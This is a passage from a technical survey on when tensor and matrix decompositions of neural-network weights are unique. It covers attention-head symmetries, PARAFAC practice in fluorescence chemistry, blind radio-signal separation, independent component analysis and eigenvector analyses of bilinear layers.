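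Recovering the separate A's and V's from the M's also requires that all hidden layers have the same width, that the input and output be at least that wide, and that L have the highest rank these widths allow. The A's and V's are then unique up to the rescalings and one invertible matrix between each pair of layers. A researcher can therefore identify which input tokens the second layer attends to and which features it uses to do so, but the entries of A₂ depend on a basis that the function doesn't determine.

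Henry and colleagues conjecture that in deep softmax networks the M's and L are generically unique, with no rescaling. They tested this on two-layer networks with queries and keys of length 2, three tokens, and widths from 3 to 10. Using random weights and 250 random inputs, they computed the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, which is the number of directions in weight space that change the function. At width 10, the network has 280 weights and the known symmetries account for 8 + 100 = 108 directions, so the conjecture predicts a rank of 172. The computed rank matched the prediction at every width. This is good evidence against unknown continuous families of alternatives in such small networks, but the conjecture also rules out isolated alternatives, which this test can't detect.

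These results leave out multiple heads and skip connections, which are standard in transformers. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) allows multiple heads in stacked softmax layers but assumes access to every layer's output, which interpretability researchers usually have. For almost all weights, a well-chosen set of d(2h + 1) + 1 inputs then determines the function of every layer, where d is the width and h is the largest number of heads in a layer. With twelve heads and a width of 768, that is 19,201 inputs. The theorem doesn't establish whether another stack with different intermediate layers could produce the same final output, and it doesn't cover MLPs or normalisation.

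### Rotary positions, shared keys and normalisation

The original transformer adds a vector for each position to the token vectors. This shifts the input and leaves a head's symmetries as they were. Many current models use rotary position embeddings instead, which divide the queries and keys of a head into two-dimensional planes and rotate each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score now depends on the distance n between the tokens:

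xᵢᵀ Aₙ xⱼ with Aₙ = W_Qᵀ Rₙ W_K

Here Rₙ rotates plane p by the angle nθ_p, and each plane has its own frequency θ_p. The matrix C now cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if the weights have full rank and the heads differ from one another, the only possible choices of C rotate and rescale each plane separately. A head of size 64 has 32 planes with two free numbers each, so its query–key freedom drops from 4,096 dimensions to 64.

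The theorems on tensors explain this result. Stacking the matrices Aₙ for different distances n gives a tensor with distance as its third mode, which a single QK matrix lacks. Over the complex numbers, a rotation by nθ is diagonal with entries e^(inθ) and e^(−inθ), so the stack is a sum of 64 rank-one terms whose strengths are these exponentials. If the query and key matrices have full rank, the vectors in the first two modes are independent. With distinct frequencies, no two terms have strengths that are proportional across distances. These are the Jennrich–Harshman conditions, so the decomposition is essentially unique. One complex scale factor remains free for each pair of conjugate terms, and it corresponds to rotating and rescaling a plane. In a rotary model, a claim about what a head compares in one plane can therefore hold for every set of weights that computes the same function.

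If several frequencies coincide, their planes can mix, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out. Frequencies that nearly coincide also cause trouble in practice. With the usual frequencies for a head of size 64, the two slowest planes turn by about 0.013 and 0.018 radians over 100 tokens. On short texts their strengths are almost proportional, and a model that mixed the two planes would behave almost the same as one that didn't, so only long texts separate them well.

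Shared keys reduce the freedom further. In grouped-query attention, several query heads use the same key and value matrices. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows for rotations of the queries and keys that the heads of a group must all change together, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes the same restriction for values and outputs. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) combines shared keys with rotary embeddings and counts one dimension of query–key freedom per group for each dimension of the head. For a layer with 32 heads of size 128, divided into 8 groups where they share keys and values, the dimensions are:

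| Type of attention | Query–key freedom | Value–output freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| Rotary | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Shared keys and values | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Rotary with shared keys and values | 1,024 | 131,072 |

Rotary embeddings don't touch the values, so single value coordinates remain as arbitrary as before.

Normalisation limits how far a head's function determines A and V. LayerNorm, a common form, subtracts the mean of a token vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation before the vector enters the head. Apart from a learned scale and shift, which the next weights can absorb, every input is then orthogonal to the all-ones vector. Adding multiples of that vector to the rows of W_Q, W_K or W_V does not change the head's output, so the function determines A and V only on the remaining 767 dimensions. Researchers should remove the all-ones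 component before decomposing either matrix, because otherwise it may appear in a leading singular vector without affecting the model.

### The freedom in a whole transformer

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that the symmetries of a multi-head layer consist of, for each head, one matrix C and one matrix N, plus reordering of the heads. They assume that the weight matrices have full column rank and that inputs can change each head's attention separately. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. This count can be checked with a formula from van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*. With 12 layers of 12 heads of size 64, the matrices C and N have 2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648 entries, about 1% of the model's weights.

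Wang and Wang also tested the theory on trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes that the theory allows preserved the outputs to machine precision, while changes that it forbids produced large errors. These results confirm that the allowed changes are symmetries. They are weak evidence that the theory includes every symmetry, because the tests covered only a few of the other possible changes, so that claim rests on the proof.

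The list omits at least one symmetry of whole models. Wang and Wang describe the full model's symmetries as the product of those of its layers, but van Nierop shows another that involves all layers at once. Skip connections prevent a layer from changing basis on its own, which it can do in a plain stack, but one can still rotate the token vectors by applying the same change of basis to every layer and the embeddings. With LayerNorm, the rotation must leave the all-ones vector in place, and for GPT-2 these rotations add 293,761 dimensions to the symmetry group. A and V are therefore unique only relative to the basis of the token vectors, and comparing a head across two models requires aligning those bases first. Tran, Bui and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no complete account of the symmetries across layers of deep models.

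They also measured how much these symmetries affect comparisons of trained weights. In one experiment they reset the first attention layer of small vision and text models, retrained it from different starting points with the other weights frozen, and averaged pairs of the retrained layers. Plain averaging raised the loss and lowered the accuracy. Reordering the heads before averaging left 41–95% of this damage, while also aligning the bases inside each head left about 7–12%. Much of the apparent difference between the retrained layers was therefore a difference in basis. When whole models were trained from scratch on a large dataset, averaging failed even after alignment. Separately trained large models may differ by more than the known symmetries, or the alignment method may have missed the best match.

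### Attention weights on a single input

Some papers on the identifiability of attention instead study whether a head's output on one fixed input determines its attention weights on that input. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) showed that it often doesn't. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. Attending only to the middle token gives the output 1, and so does attending half to the first and half to the last. In general, the output is a weighted sum of the vectors Vxⱼ, which span at most 64 dimensions in a head of size 64. For an input of t tokens, each row has t weights, which must reproduce the output and sum to one. These requirements generically impose 65 constraints, leaving t − 65 free dimensions when t is larger than 65.

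Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that this counts weights the head could never produce. Scores come from queries and keys of length 64, so the score matrix has rank at most 64, however long the input. They agree that the weights are unique for inputs of up to 64 tokens, and argue that for longer inputs the key size limits the alternatives. A rough count supports both sides. For 512 tokens of width 512, fixing the head's output and requiring each row of weights to sum to 1 leaves 512 × 447 = 228,864 free dimensions over all rows. The limit on the rank of the scores cuts this by seven-eighths, to 64 × 447 = 28,608, which still leaves many alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose smaller keys or larger values to reduce the number of free dimensions further.

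This is consistent with the theorems on weights. A single output may be compatible with many attention patterns, but the outputs on all inputs determine A for every head that attends differently from the others and has a nonzero OV matrix. A then determines the pattern on each input. The ambiguity does weaken the explanation that a head produced a particular output because it attended to a certain word, since other patterns would have produced the same output. Changing the attention weights and observing the effect would be a better test.

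In the usual attention design, the head sizes add up to the width of the token vectors. The combined output matrix is then generically invertible, and multiplying the sum of the heads' contributions by its inverse recovers every head's output. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) notes this invertibility, so its conclusion that no linear map can recover one head's contribution from the sum is too strong for this design. Separation becomes impossible in general after the skip connection adds the old token vector, because later layers receive only the total. A researcher with access to the model can still record each head's output before the addition.

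## Laboratory and signal-processing practice, where the true parts can be checked

A theorem can establish that a decomposition is unique, but nobody has an independent list of a language model's true parts to check it against. Chemists who mix their own samples and radio engineers who know the transmitted messages can make that check. Both use CP decompositions, and their experience shows how often the recovered parts are the right ones and what goes wrong when they aren't.

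### Why fluorescence data have the CP form

A fluorescent compound absorbs light and re-emits it at a longer wavelength. A fluorometer illuminates a sample at one excitation wavelength after another and records the intensity at every emission wavelength, which gives one matrix per sample. Stacking the matrices of several samples gives a tensor whose three modes are sample, excitation and emission.

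If the samples contain only one compound, each entry is a product aᵢbⱼcₖ, where aᵢ is the concentration in sample i, bⱼ is how strongly the compound absorbs at excitation wavelength j, and cₖ is the share of its emission at wavelength k. The intensities of different compounds add up, so the tensor for a mixture has a CP decomposition with one rank-one term per compound.

This form requires the emission spectrum to have the same shape whichever wavelength excites the compound, and the intensity to be proportional to the concentration. Beer's law makes the second condition approximately true. Absorbance A is proportional to concentration, and a sample absorbs a fraction 1 − 10^(−A) of the light, which is close to 2.3A when A is small. *Blind Multilinear Identification* (2012) obtains the sum of rank-one terms from this linear approximation, so the sum holds only at low concentrations.

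For fluorescence data, the Jennrich–Harshman theorem requires that the excitation spectra are linearly independent, that the emission spectra are linearly independent, and that no two compounds occur in the same ratio in every sample. Two samples are enough if these conditions hold. The b's and c's are then the spectra of the pure compounds up to scale, and the a's are proportional to their concentrations. In *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC*, Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues (2013) counted 238 studies from 2011 and 2012 that used the method to interpret data, over 70% of which analysed fluorescence.

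### Mixtures of known composition

Researchers still test new methods on a small data set from a 1997 tutorial by the chemist Rasmus Bro. It contains five laboratory-made samples with different amounts of the amino acids tyrosine, tryptophan and phenylalanine. The data cover 61 excitation and 201 emission wavelengths, according to *Amino acids fluorescence data* in the documentation of the statistics package rrcov3way. In *Supervised multiway factorization* (2016), each of three fitted terms followed the known concentrations of a different amino acid. However, the method used those concentrations during the fit, which accounts for some of the agreement.

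The amino acids are also an easy case, because whoever mixed the samples varied the amounts almost independently, and nobody designs a trained network this way. Faber, Bro and Hopke (2002), in *Recent developments in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC algorithms*, calculated how far each profile in a three-term fit overlaps with the others, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. The excitation spectra of tryptophan and tyrosine scored below 0.3, but all three concentration profiles scored above 0.9 because of how the samples were mixed.

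A harder test uses 27 mixtures of hydroquinone, tryptophan, phenylalanine and dopa, for which Dorrit Baunsgaard had also measured the pure compounds. Three of the mixtures are so concentrated that they badly violate the linear approximation. *Casewise and Cellwise Robust Multilinear Principal Component Analysis* (2025) first smoothed the data with a method that gives little weight to unusual samples and entries, then fitted four terms to the 19 mixtures that had kept their full weight. All the recovered spectra aligned well with the pure ones. With a standard smoothing method that lacks this protection, the outliers strongly distorted the spectra. The paper compares the spectra only in plots, without a numerical score, so the result is better evidence that the method found the right compounds than that it recovered their spectra precisely.

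Faber and colleagues tested the effect of fitting too many terms by fitting six to each of two sets of 15 four-compound mixtures. They made three versions of the first set, leaving out a different third of the emission wavelengths each time. In every version, four of the six terms agreed with the four-term solution to at least 99.5%, and the surplus terms had little effect on estimates of the known concentrations. But the two surplus terms also came out nearly the same in all three versions, so a term can be repeatable without corresponding to anything in the sample. The versions shared many measurements, so any systematic errors the surplus terms described could recur.

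For the second set, the laboratory measured every sample six times. The surplus terms now differed between repeats, and in one or two repeats each algorithm also missed some of the four real terms. A fast method that averages all samples into two slices failed even with the correct number of terms, which fits Beltrán and colleagues' finding that algorithms of that type can be unstable. Faber and colleagues took the best-fitting four-term solution as the truth, so their agreement figures measure stability, not the match with pure spectra.

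A fitted model can miss a faint compound. Elkhoudary, Abdel Salam and colleagues (2026), in *PARAFAC-Assisted Excitation–Emission Matrix Fluorescence*, added known amounts of two drugs to human urine, with 1,000–6,000 nanograms per millilitre of norfloxacin but only 15–80 of metoclopramide. When they fitted a single model to the whole range of wavelengths, it had one term for norfloxacin and one for the urine's own fluorescence, but none for metoclopramide. Including a weak signal reduces the error of a least-squares fit very little. They then fitted separate models to two narrower ranges of emission wavelengths, and in five test mixtures the estimates for both drugs came within 7% of the true amounts.

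They could choose those ranges because they knew where each drug emits light. A fit to all of a network's weights may miss a small mechanism just as easily, but a researcher who doesn't know the mechanism exists can't choose a part of the tensor that would reveal it.

### How chemists decide whether to trust a fit

Most software fits the terms by alternating least squares. It starts from random vectors and solves for one factor matrix at a time, holding the other two fixed, until the fit stops improving. No step can make the fit worse, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum. Murphy and colleagues advise repeating the fit from many random starts and keeping the solution with the smallest error. This guards against a poor start, though the starts may all miss the best solution if it is hard to find. Repeating the fit also cannot reveal that the number of terms is wrong.

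The next step is to subtract the model from the data and inspect the residual, which should look like random noise if the model has the right number of terms. A peak suggests a missing compound, while a peak next to a trough suggests that two poorly fitting terms are sharing one compound. The drug experiment shows that this check can miss a weak compound, because its signal can be lost among the residuals of stronger ones.

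Chemists often require all concentrations and spectra to be non-negative, since negative values are physically impossible. The constraint also prevents degeneracy, because non-negative terms cannot cancel and so no term can be larger than the sum. Murphy and colleagues warn that the constraint can hide problems that need a different remedy, such as a faulty sample. It makes the spectra look plausible even if the CP form is wrong.

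Core consistency, which Bro and Henk Kiers introduced in 2003, tests the CP form itself. A CP decomposition is a Tucker decomposition whose core has ones where all three indices are equal and zeros elsewhere. To calculate the score, one keeps the fitted factor matrices, finds the core G that gives the best fit with them, and compares G with the ideal core, here called I:

core consistency = 100 · (1 − ‖G − I‖² / R)

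If the data follow the CP form and the terms are right, allowing the vectors of different terms to combine should hardly improve the fit, so the core consistency score is near 100. A surplus term has to describe noise, which does not have the CP form, so allowing these combinations improves the fit a great deal and the score falls. TLViz's *Core consistency*, a software tutorial, reports a score of 99.8 for three terms on Bro's amino acid data and a score below zero for four. The usual rule is to choose the largest number of terms that still gives a high score.

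A high score does not rule out having too few terms. With one term, the core has a single entry, which the fit has already set to its best value, so the score is always 100. *A Fluorescence-Based Sensor Combined with Chemometric and Deep Learning Approaches*, a study on detecting coconut milk in cow's milk, shows why chemists combine the score with the share of variance that the model explains. One term scored 100 but explained only 52% of the variance, two terms scored 98.7 and explained 95.7%, and three terms scored zero.

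Core consistency also leads analysts to reject some good models. Small departures from the ideal core add up when there are many terms, and noise or a few terms with similar profiles can also lower the score. Murphy and colleagues report that models of natural organic matter with five or more terms often have low or negative scores, even when other strong evidence indicates that they describe real chemistry. Halberg, Bevilacqua and Rinnan (2023), in *Is core consistency a too conservative diagnostic?*, found the same for complex samples such as food, and recommend checking whether the spectra make chemical sense.

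Split-half analysis tests whether separate sets of samples lead to the same terms. In a common version, the chemist divides the samples into four groups and combines these into halves in three ways, such as groups 1 and 2 against groups 3 and 4. After fitting a model to each half, the chemist pairs up the terms and compares their spectra, usually with the Tucker congruence coefficient, which is the cosine between two vectors. *Impact of dataset diversity on accuracy and sensitivity of parallel factor analysis* cites a convention that treats two spectra as equal above 0.95 and as fairly similar from 0.85 to 0.94.

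Those thresholds would mean something different for a network. Two vectors of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 already have a cosine of about 0.75, and unrelated spectra can also be similar because they are smooth and non-negative. Random vectors in 768 dimensions whose entries can be positive or negative typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.85 would therefore be strong evidence of a match in a network, although the vectors would still be 32 degrees apart.

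How the chemist divides the samples also matters. Murphy and colleagues analysed 224 samples from four surveys of San Francisco Bay in different months of 2006. When they assigned samples alternately to two halves, the halves gave very similar six-term models. When they grouped the samples by survey, the models agreed somewhat less well, but the comparison was more informative because it suggested that the main components were the same throughout the year. Two halves can also give similar models that are both wrong, as the surplus terms in the first experiment by Faber and colleagues illustrate.

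The test can also fail in the other direction. *Resampling as a Robust Measure of Model Complexity in PARAFAC Models* (2024) finds that split-half analysis and core consistency seem to underestimate the number of terms in complex samples. This happens in split-half analysis because one fit getting stuck in a local minimum can be enough to make the two halves disagree. The paper proposes drawing many subsets of the data instead, fitting each from several starting points, and comparing the resulting models.

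The most direct check is to compare a term's spectrum with that of a pure compound. Even without a pure spectrum to compare, chemists know roughly what a term's spectrum should look like. Murphy and colleagues explain that the emission spectrum of an ordinary organic compound in water has a single peak, lies at longer wavelengths than the excitation, and does not change abruptly over a few nanometres. A term that breaks these rules is suspect even if it fits the data well. If chemists think they know which compound a term represents, they can also add a measured amount of that compound to the sample and see whether the term grows.

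### What breaks the model

Some of the light that reaches the detector has bounced off the sample without changing wavelength, so it appears along the diagonal of each sample's matrix. A diagonal matrix with sixty non-zero entries has rank 60, so a CP model would need dozens of terms to describe this one physical process. Chemists therefore treat the affected entries as missing or interpolate them from the values on either side. Interpolation can broaden a narrow peak next to the gap.

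High concentrations break proportionality, because the sample absorbs some of the light on its way in and out. Murphy and colleagues put this effect at more than 6% once the absorbance exceeds 0.05 in a standard cuvette. Chemists can dilute the sample or correct for the effect by measuring absorbance separately. *Variability of Bile Baseline Excitation-emission Fluorescence of Two Tropical Freshwater Fish Species* reports that the model failed on concentrated bile, and its analysis kept only samples diluted at least 400 times.

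When two compounds keep the same ratio in every sample, their terms share the vector a, and the data determine only the sum of the two terms. In noisy data, a nearly constant ratio has a similar effect. Dilution by rain makes all the compounds in a river rise and fall together, so chemists scale each sample to the same total signal. Scaling can't help if two compounds always come from one source in fixed proportions. Murphy and colleagues note that two-thirds of the studies of natural organic matter published between 2003 and 2010 found fewer than seven terms, although natural water presumably contains many more fluorescent compounds. Some of those terms probably represent groups of compounds. If a network always uses two mechanisms together, a decomposition may likewise combine them into one term.

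Shifting profiles require a different model. In chromatography, compounds travel through a column and leave it at different times, and a detector records a spectrum at each moment. The time at which a compound leaves can vary from run to run, so it has no single time profile that all samples share. PARAFAC2 gives each sample its own profiles. The slice for sample k becomes

Xₖ = A Dₖ Bₖᵀ, where BₖᵀBₖ is the same for every k

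The columns of A are the spectra, Dₖ holds the amounts in sample k, and the columns of Bₖ are the time profiles in that sample. The condition on BₖᵀBₖ fixes the overlap between every pair of profiles. The model is therefore exact if all peaks move by the same amount, but only approximate if one peak drifts towards another, because their overlap changes.

To fit PARAFAC2, one writes Bₖ = PₖF, where F is common to all samples and the columns of Pₖ are orthonormal. Multiplying the slice Xₖ by Pₖ gives A DₖFᵀ, which is an ordinary CP model. The algorithm alternates between estimating each Pₖ and improving the CP model of the multiplied slices.

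The extra freedom makes uniqueness harder to achieve. Because Pₖ can be any matrix with orthonormal columns, the data constrain the shared quantities only through XₖXₖᵀ = A DₖBₖᵀBₖDₖAᵀ. With R compounds, each sample supplies R(R+1)/2 numbers and adds R unknown amounts. After we fix the scales, A has R(R−1) free parameters within the space of the spectra, and the overlaps have R(R−1)/2. Equating the counts shows that PARAFAC2 needs at least three samples, whereas ordinary CP needs two.

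Choosing the number of terms is also difficult. Kamstrup-Nielsen, Johnsen and Bro propose applying core consistency to the CP model inside the PARAFAC2 algorithm, in *Core consistency diagnostic in PARAFAC2*. *Probabilistic PARAFAC2* (2018) found that, on the amino acid data, the standard algorithm gave noisy, incorrect profiles when it had too many terms. A version that models the uncertainty in the vectors recovered the three amino acids with up to six terms when it assumed equal noise throughout, but only with up to four when it let the noise vary.

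### Separating radio users without their codes

In code-division radio, many users transmit at the same time on the same frequency. Each user multiplies every symbol by a personal code, a short sequence of numbers, and a conventional receiver needs the codes to separate the users. Sidiropoulos and colleagues list separating users without the codes as one application of tensor methods.

In 2000, Nicholas Sidiropoulos, Georgios Giannakis and Rasmus Bro worked out how to do this. A base station with several antennas receives the sum of all users' signals. At antenna i, code position j and symbol k, each user contributes aᵢbⱼsₖ, where aᵢ is the strength with which the user's signal reaches the antenna, bⱼ is an entry of the user's code and sₖ is a symbol of the message. The sum is a CP decomposition with one term per user, as long as each user's code and signal path stay the same throughout the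 recording.

Kruskal's theorem then guarantees that no other messages fit the received signal. With four antennas, codes of length eight and ten users, the k-ranks are 4, 8 and 10 if the vectors are in general position and the messages are long enough to be linearly independent. These add up to the required 22, so the receiver can separate the ten users even though the number of antennas and the code length are both less than ten. In simulations, the method performed nearly as well as a standard receiver that knows the codes and the signal paths.

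Uniqueness matters in practice here because any other decomposition would give the wrong messages, and an engineer can count the wrong symbols. The remaining ambiguities are easy to handle, since a known symbol at the start of each message fixes its scale, and the order of the users matters only for deciding who sent what.

### Independent sources

Independent component analysis separates signals when the data have only two modes. Suppose several microphones record several speakers, each recording a different mixture of their voices. The recordings form a matrix X = AS, where the rows of S are the sources and A holds the mixing strengths. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between A and S gives another factorization of X. The method removes this freedom by assuming that the sources are statistically independent.

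Requiring the recovered signals to be uncorrelated, with equal variance, reduces the freedom to a rotation. To see what happens next, let two independent sources s₁ and s₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The rotated signals are still uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is non-zero the other is zero. If s₁ and s₂ were Gaussian with equal variance, y₁ and y₂ would also be independent, and no amount of data could reveal the rotation. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the sources are unique up to order and scale if they are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian.

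The fourth cumulant measures the difference. For a signal s with mean zero, it is κ = E[s⁴] − 3E[s²]², where E is the average, and a Gaussian has κ = 0. The two-valued sources have κ = −2. Rotating them by an angle θ gives signals with κ = −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), whose magnitude shrinks to 1 at 45 degrees, so searching for the κ farthest from zero finds the original sources.

The cumulants of all combinations of four recordings form a tensor with four modes, and independence gives it the CP form

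κ₁ a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + … + κ_R a_R⊗a_R⊗a_R⊗a_R

where the a's are the columns of A. A Gaussian source has κ = 0 and drops out. The missing modes thus come from the statistics of the signals and not from another set of measurements. Applied to a network's activations, the method has one advantage, since a feature that is usually absent is far from Gaussian. Independence is much less plausible. French text and the names of French towns tend to occur together, and that dependence adds terms to the tensor that do not belong to any one feature.

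### What carries over to networks

In chemistry, each compound contributes one rank-one term to the extent that the samples obey Beer's law. A bilinear layer has an exact, noise-free CP form with one term per hidden neuron because engineers built the layer that way, but no law guarantees that one neuron, or one term of a shorter approximation, corresponds to one mechanism. For an attention tensor or an activation tensor, there isn't even a guarantee that a short sum of rank-one terms will fit well.

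Several of the chemists' checks also need adapting. Core consistency requires independent vectors in every mode, because otherwise many different cores fit equally well. It therefore has no definite value for a bilinear layer with more neurons than inputs, or for more than twelve terms in a stack of twelve heads. Non-negativity is hard to justify for weights, which take both signs. Split-half analysis makes sense for recorded activations, where researchers can divide the inputs into halves that differ in language or subject matter. Weights have no comparable set of samples, and we have no reason to expect one half of a model's heads to contain the same terms as the other.

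The closest equivalent to a pure sample would be a network in which one researcher had installed a known mechanism before another decomposed the weights. In a network that nobody designed, a researcher can strengthen one term, predict how the output should change, and compare the prediction with the result, much as a chemist adds a measured amount of a compound to a sample.

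## Experiments on trained bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on the weights of trained bilinear layers, and one of them resembles a chemist's test with a mixture of known composition. Their method starts from an output direction that already has a meaning, such as the one that raises an image classifier's score for the digit 5. Combining the layer's outputs along that direction gives one interaction matrix Q. Its eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ express the output as

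xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

The calculation needs no input data. But because Q is a matrix, its eigenvectors are unique only if its eigenvalues differ and the researcher requires the vectors to be orthogonal.

### Handwritten digits

The main test case was a classifier for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The classifier has a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear output. Many of the leading eigenvectors look like strokes or whole digits when translated back into pixels. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the top stroke at two different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom curve. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

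Across five training runs, the top eigenvectors for the same digit had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on model size. In an earlier version of this work, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) matched each eigenvector with its closest counterpart in another run and found similarities of around 0.9 for the top five or so. Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are still 37 degrees apart. The agreement is good evidence that separate runs learn similar functions, but weaker evidence that the eigenvectors are the layer's actual parts, because any fixed rule for splitting a matrix tends to give similar results for similar matrices.

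The eigenvectors also depend on how the model was trained. Without noise in the training images, they put large weights on rarely active pixels near the edge. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues removed these artefacts with noise and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), and accuracy stayed the same. So two equally accurate classifiers can have visibly different eigenvectors.

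Even a fixed function doesn't determine the eigenvectors, because the embedding can change. In a classifier without normalisation, we can multiply the embedding matrix E by any invertible matrix G, and L and R by G⁻¹, without changing any output. Q then becomes G⁻ᵀQG⁻¹, whose eigenvectors generally correspond to different pixel patterns. For example, neither v₁ nor v₂ is an eigenvector of the matrix Q₁ = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ from the two-slice example. But if the embedding has rows v₁ and ½v₂, the Q for the same function is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and its eigenvectors correspond to v₁ and v₂.

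Weight decay favours some choices of G over others, which may explain part of the agreement between runs. Computing the eigenvectors of EᵀQE, the interaction matrix between pixels, would be safer, because the function does determine that matrix. The problem is smaller in transformers that normalise their token vectors, because only rotations are free there, and rotations preserve right angles.

### A planted pattern

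For a test with a known answer, Pearce and colleagues used a challenge set by Stephen Casper. The classifier has to answer "true" if an image closely resembles either a hidden target (a particular handwritten 1) or the target's negative. They trained a bilinear model on this rule and took the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs as the output direction. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector was enough to perform the task. The layer squares e·x, so a single eigenvector e can respond to both the target and its negative. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to overfit the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation. The model needed biases, since without them it learned quadratic patterns that didn't generalise.

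This shows that a rule can be found from the weights without any data, but it hardly tests orthogonality. With one dominant pattern, Q is close to a rank-one matrix, which determines its vector without any added constraint. Suppose the classifier had learned two equally important targets, t₁ and t₂, of equal length and with a cosine of 0.5. The eigenvectors of t₁t₁ᵀ + t₂t₂ᵀ point along t₁ + t₂ and t₁ − t₂. The top one has a cosine of 0.87 with both targets, which is about as close as the top eigenvectors of separate MNIST runs were to each other. It would also recur in every run that learned the same function. A planted task with two overlapping targets would therefore be a much harder test.

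Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to be monosemantic (to respond to only one concept), and they expect orthogonality to limit interpretability when many eigenvalues are large. In an earlier paper, they warn that orthogonality could divide one feature among several eigenvectors, and that unrelated features could share an eigenvector if they rarely occur together. In a one-layer language model, the top eigenvector for the word "swim" responded to the phrase "love to" and also to putting on clothes, which fits "swim" as the start of "swimsuit".

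Pearce and colleagues also tested whether the digit eigenvectors affect the classifier's decisions. They used one eigenvector for the digit 3 to build a mask that activates that eigenvector but none of the other leading ones, and added the mask to the images. Accuracy fell much further than with a randomly shuffled mask, and the model misclassified more images as a 3. The mask did not look like a 3. This is good evidence that the eigenvector affects the classifier's decisions, though a direction that blends two patterns could produce the same results.

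### Sentiment and negation in a language model

The inner layers of a deep language model have no ready-made output directions like those for the ten digits, so Pearce and colleagues used directions from sparse autoencoders. They examined a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. One output feature in its fourth layer fires on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words more likely to follow. Its strongest interactions resemble an AND gate. Negation features and features that promote negative words do little separately, but together they activate the output feature, reversing the sentiment of the next word.

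The interaction matrix for this feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A pair of opposite and nearly equal eigenvalues is what a single product of two directions produces. With unit eigenvectors v and w for the two outliers, the earlier formula for factoring a rank-2 block gives

l = √0.62 v + √0.66 w and r = √0.62 v − √0.66 w

The cosine between l and r is (0.62 − 0.66)/(0.62 + 0.66), or about −0.03, so they are almost perpendicular, and each is about 45 degrees from both eigenvectors. This fits a finding by Pearce and colleagues that a sentiment feature alone activates the two eigenvectors equally and their contributions cancel. That would happen if l and r were roughly the directions for sentiment and negation. The product (l·x)(r·x) seems the better description because it gives each concept its own vector. It is also the only way to factor these two terms into a product,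 even without requiring the vectors to be orthogonal.

Both descriptions leave out the remaining eigenvalues. The two-eigenvector approximation has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation on inputs where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that such circuits exist but not how common they are.

Their broader survey covered output features in three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. Approximating a feature with one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. These figures again exclude inputs on which the feature is inactive, where the correlation is generally lower. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. More importantly for uniqueness, the approximation depends only on the sum of the two terms, so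 every other way of splitting that sum gives the same correlation. A high correlation is therefore evidence that the computation has low rank, but not that the eigenvectors are the right parts to split it into.

The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on one layer, each for twice as long as the one before. From the shortest run to the longest, the mean correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the usual quality measures barely changed (normalised reconstruction error, for example, fell from 0.17 to 0.15). A researcher who checked only those measures could easily pick output directions for which the layer seems to have no simple structure.

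### Several outputs at once

When no meaningful output directions are available, Pearce and colleagues use a higher-order SVD. They flatten the interaction matrix for each output into a long row, stack the rows and take an ordinary SVD, which gives

T = σ₁ u₁⊗q₁ + σ₂ u₂⊗q₂ + …

Each u is an output direction, and each q is an interaction matrix that can be split further into eigenvectors. In an MNIST model, the leading direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. The researchers did not find these results much more interpretable than those for single digits.

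As in a Tucker decomposition, the tensor determines only the spaces that the u's and the q's span, and the orthogonality requirement determines the directions within them. Suppose a layer has two units, d₁⊗Q₁ and d₂⊗Q₂, with unit output vectors 60 degrees apart and mutually orthogonal matrices of equal norm. The higher-order SVD pairs d₁ + d₂ with Q₁ + Q₂, and d₁ − d₂ with Q₁ − Q₂, so each term mixes the two units and neither original unit appears in the decomposition.

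Pearce and colleagues also show how to write the whole tensor as a sum of rank-one terms, one for each eigenvector of each digit. This decomposition is not unique, because all the terms for one digit share an output vector.

A joint decomposition would instead look for one set of input vectors that serves all the digits. With these vectors as the columns of V, the interaction matrix for digit k would be

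Qₖ = V Dₖ Vᵀ

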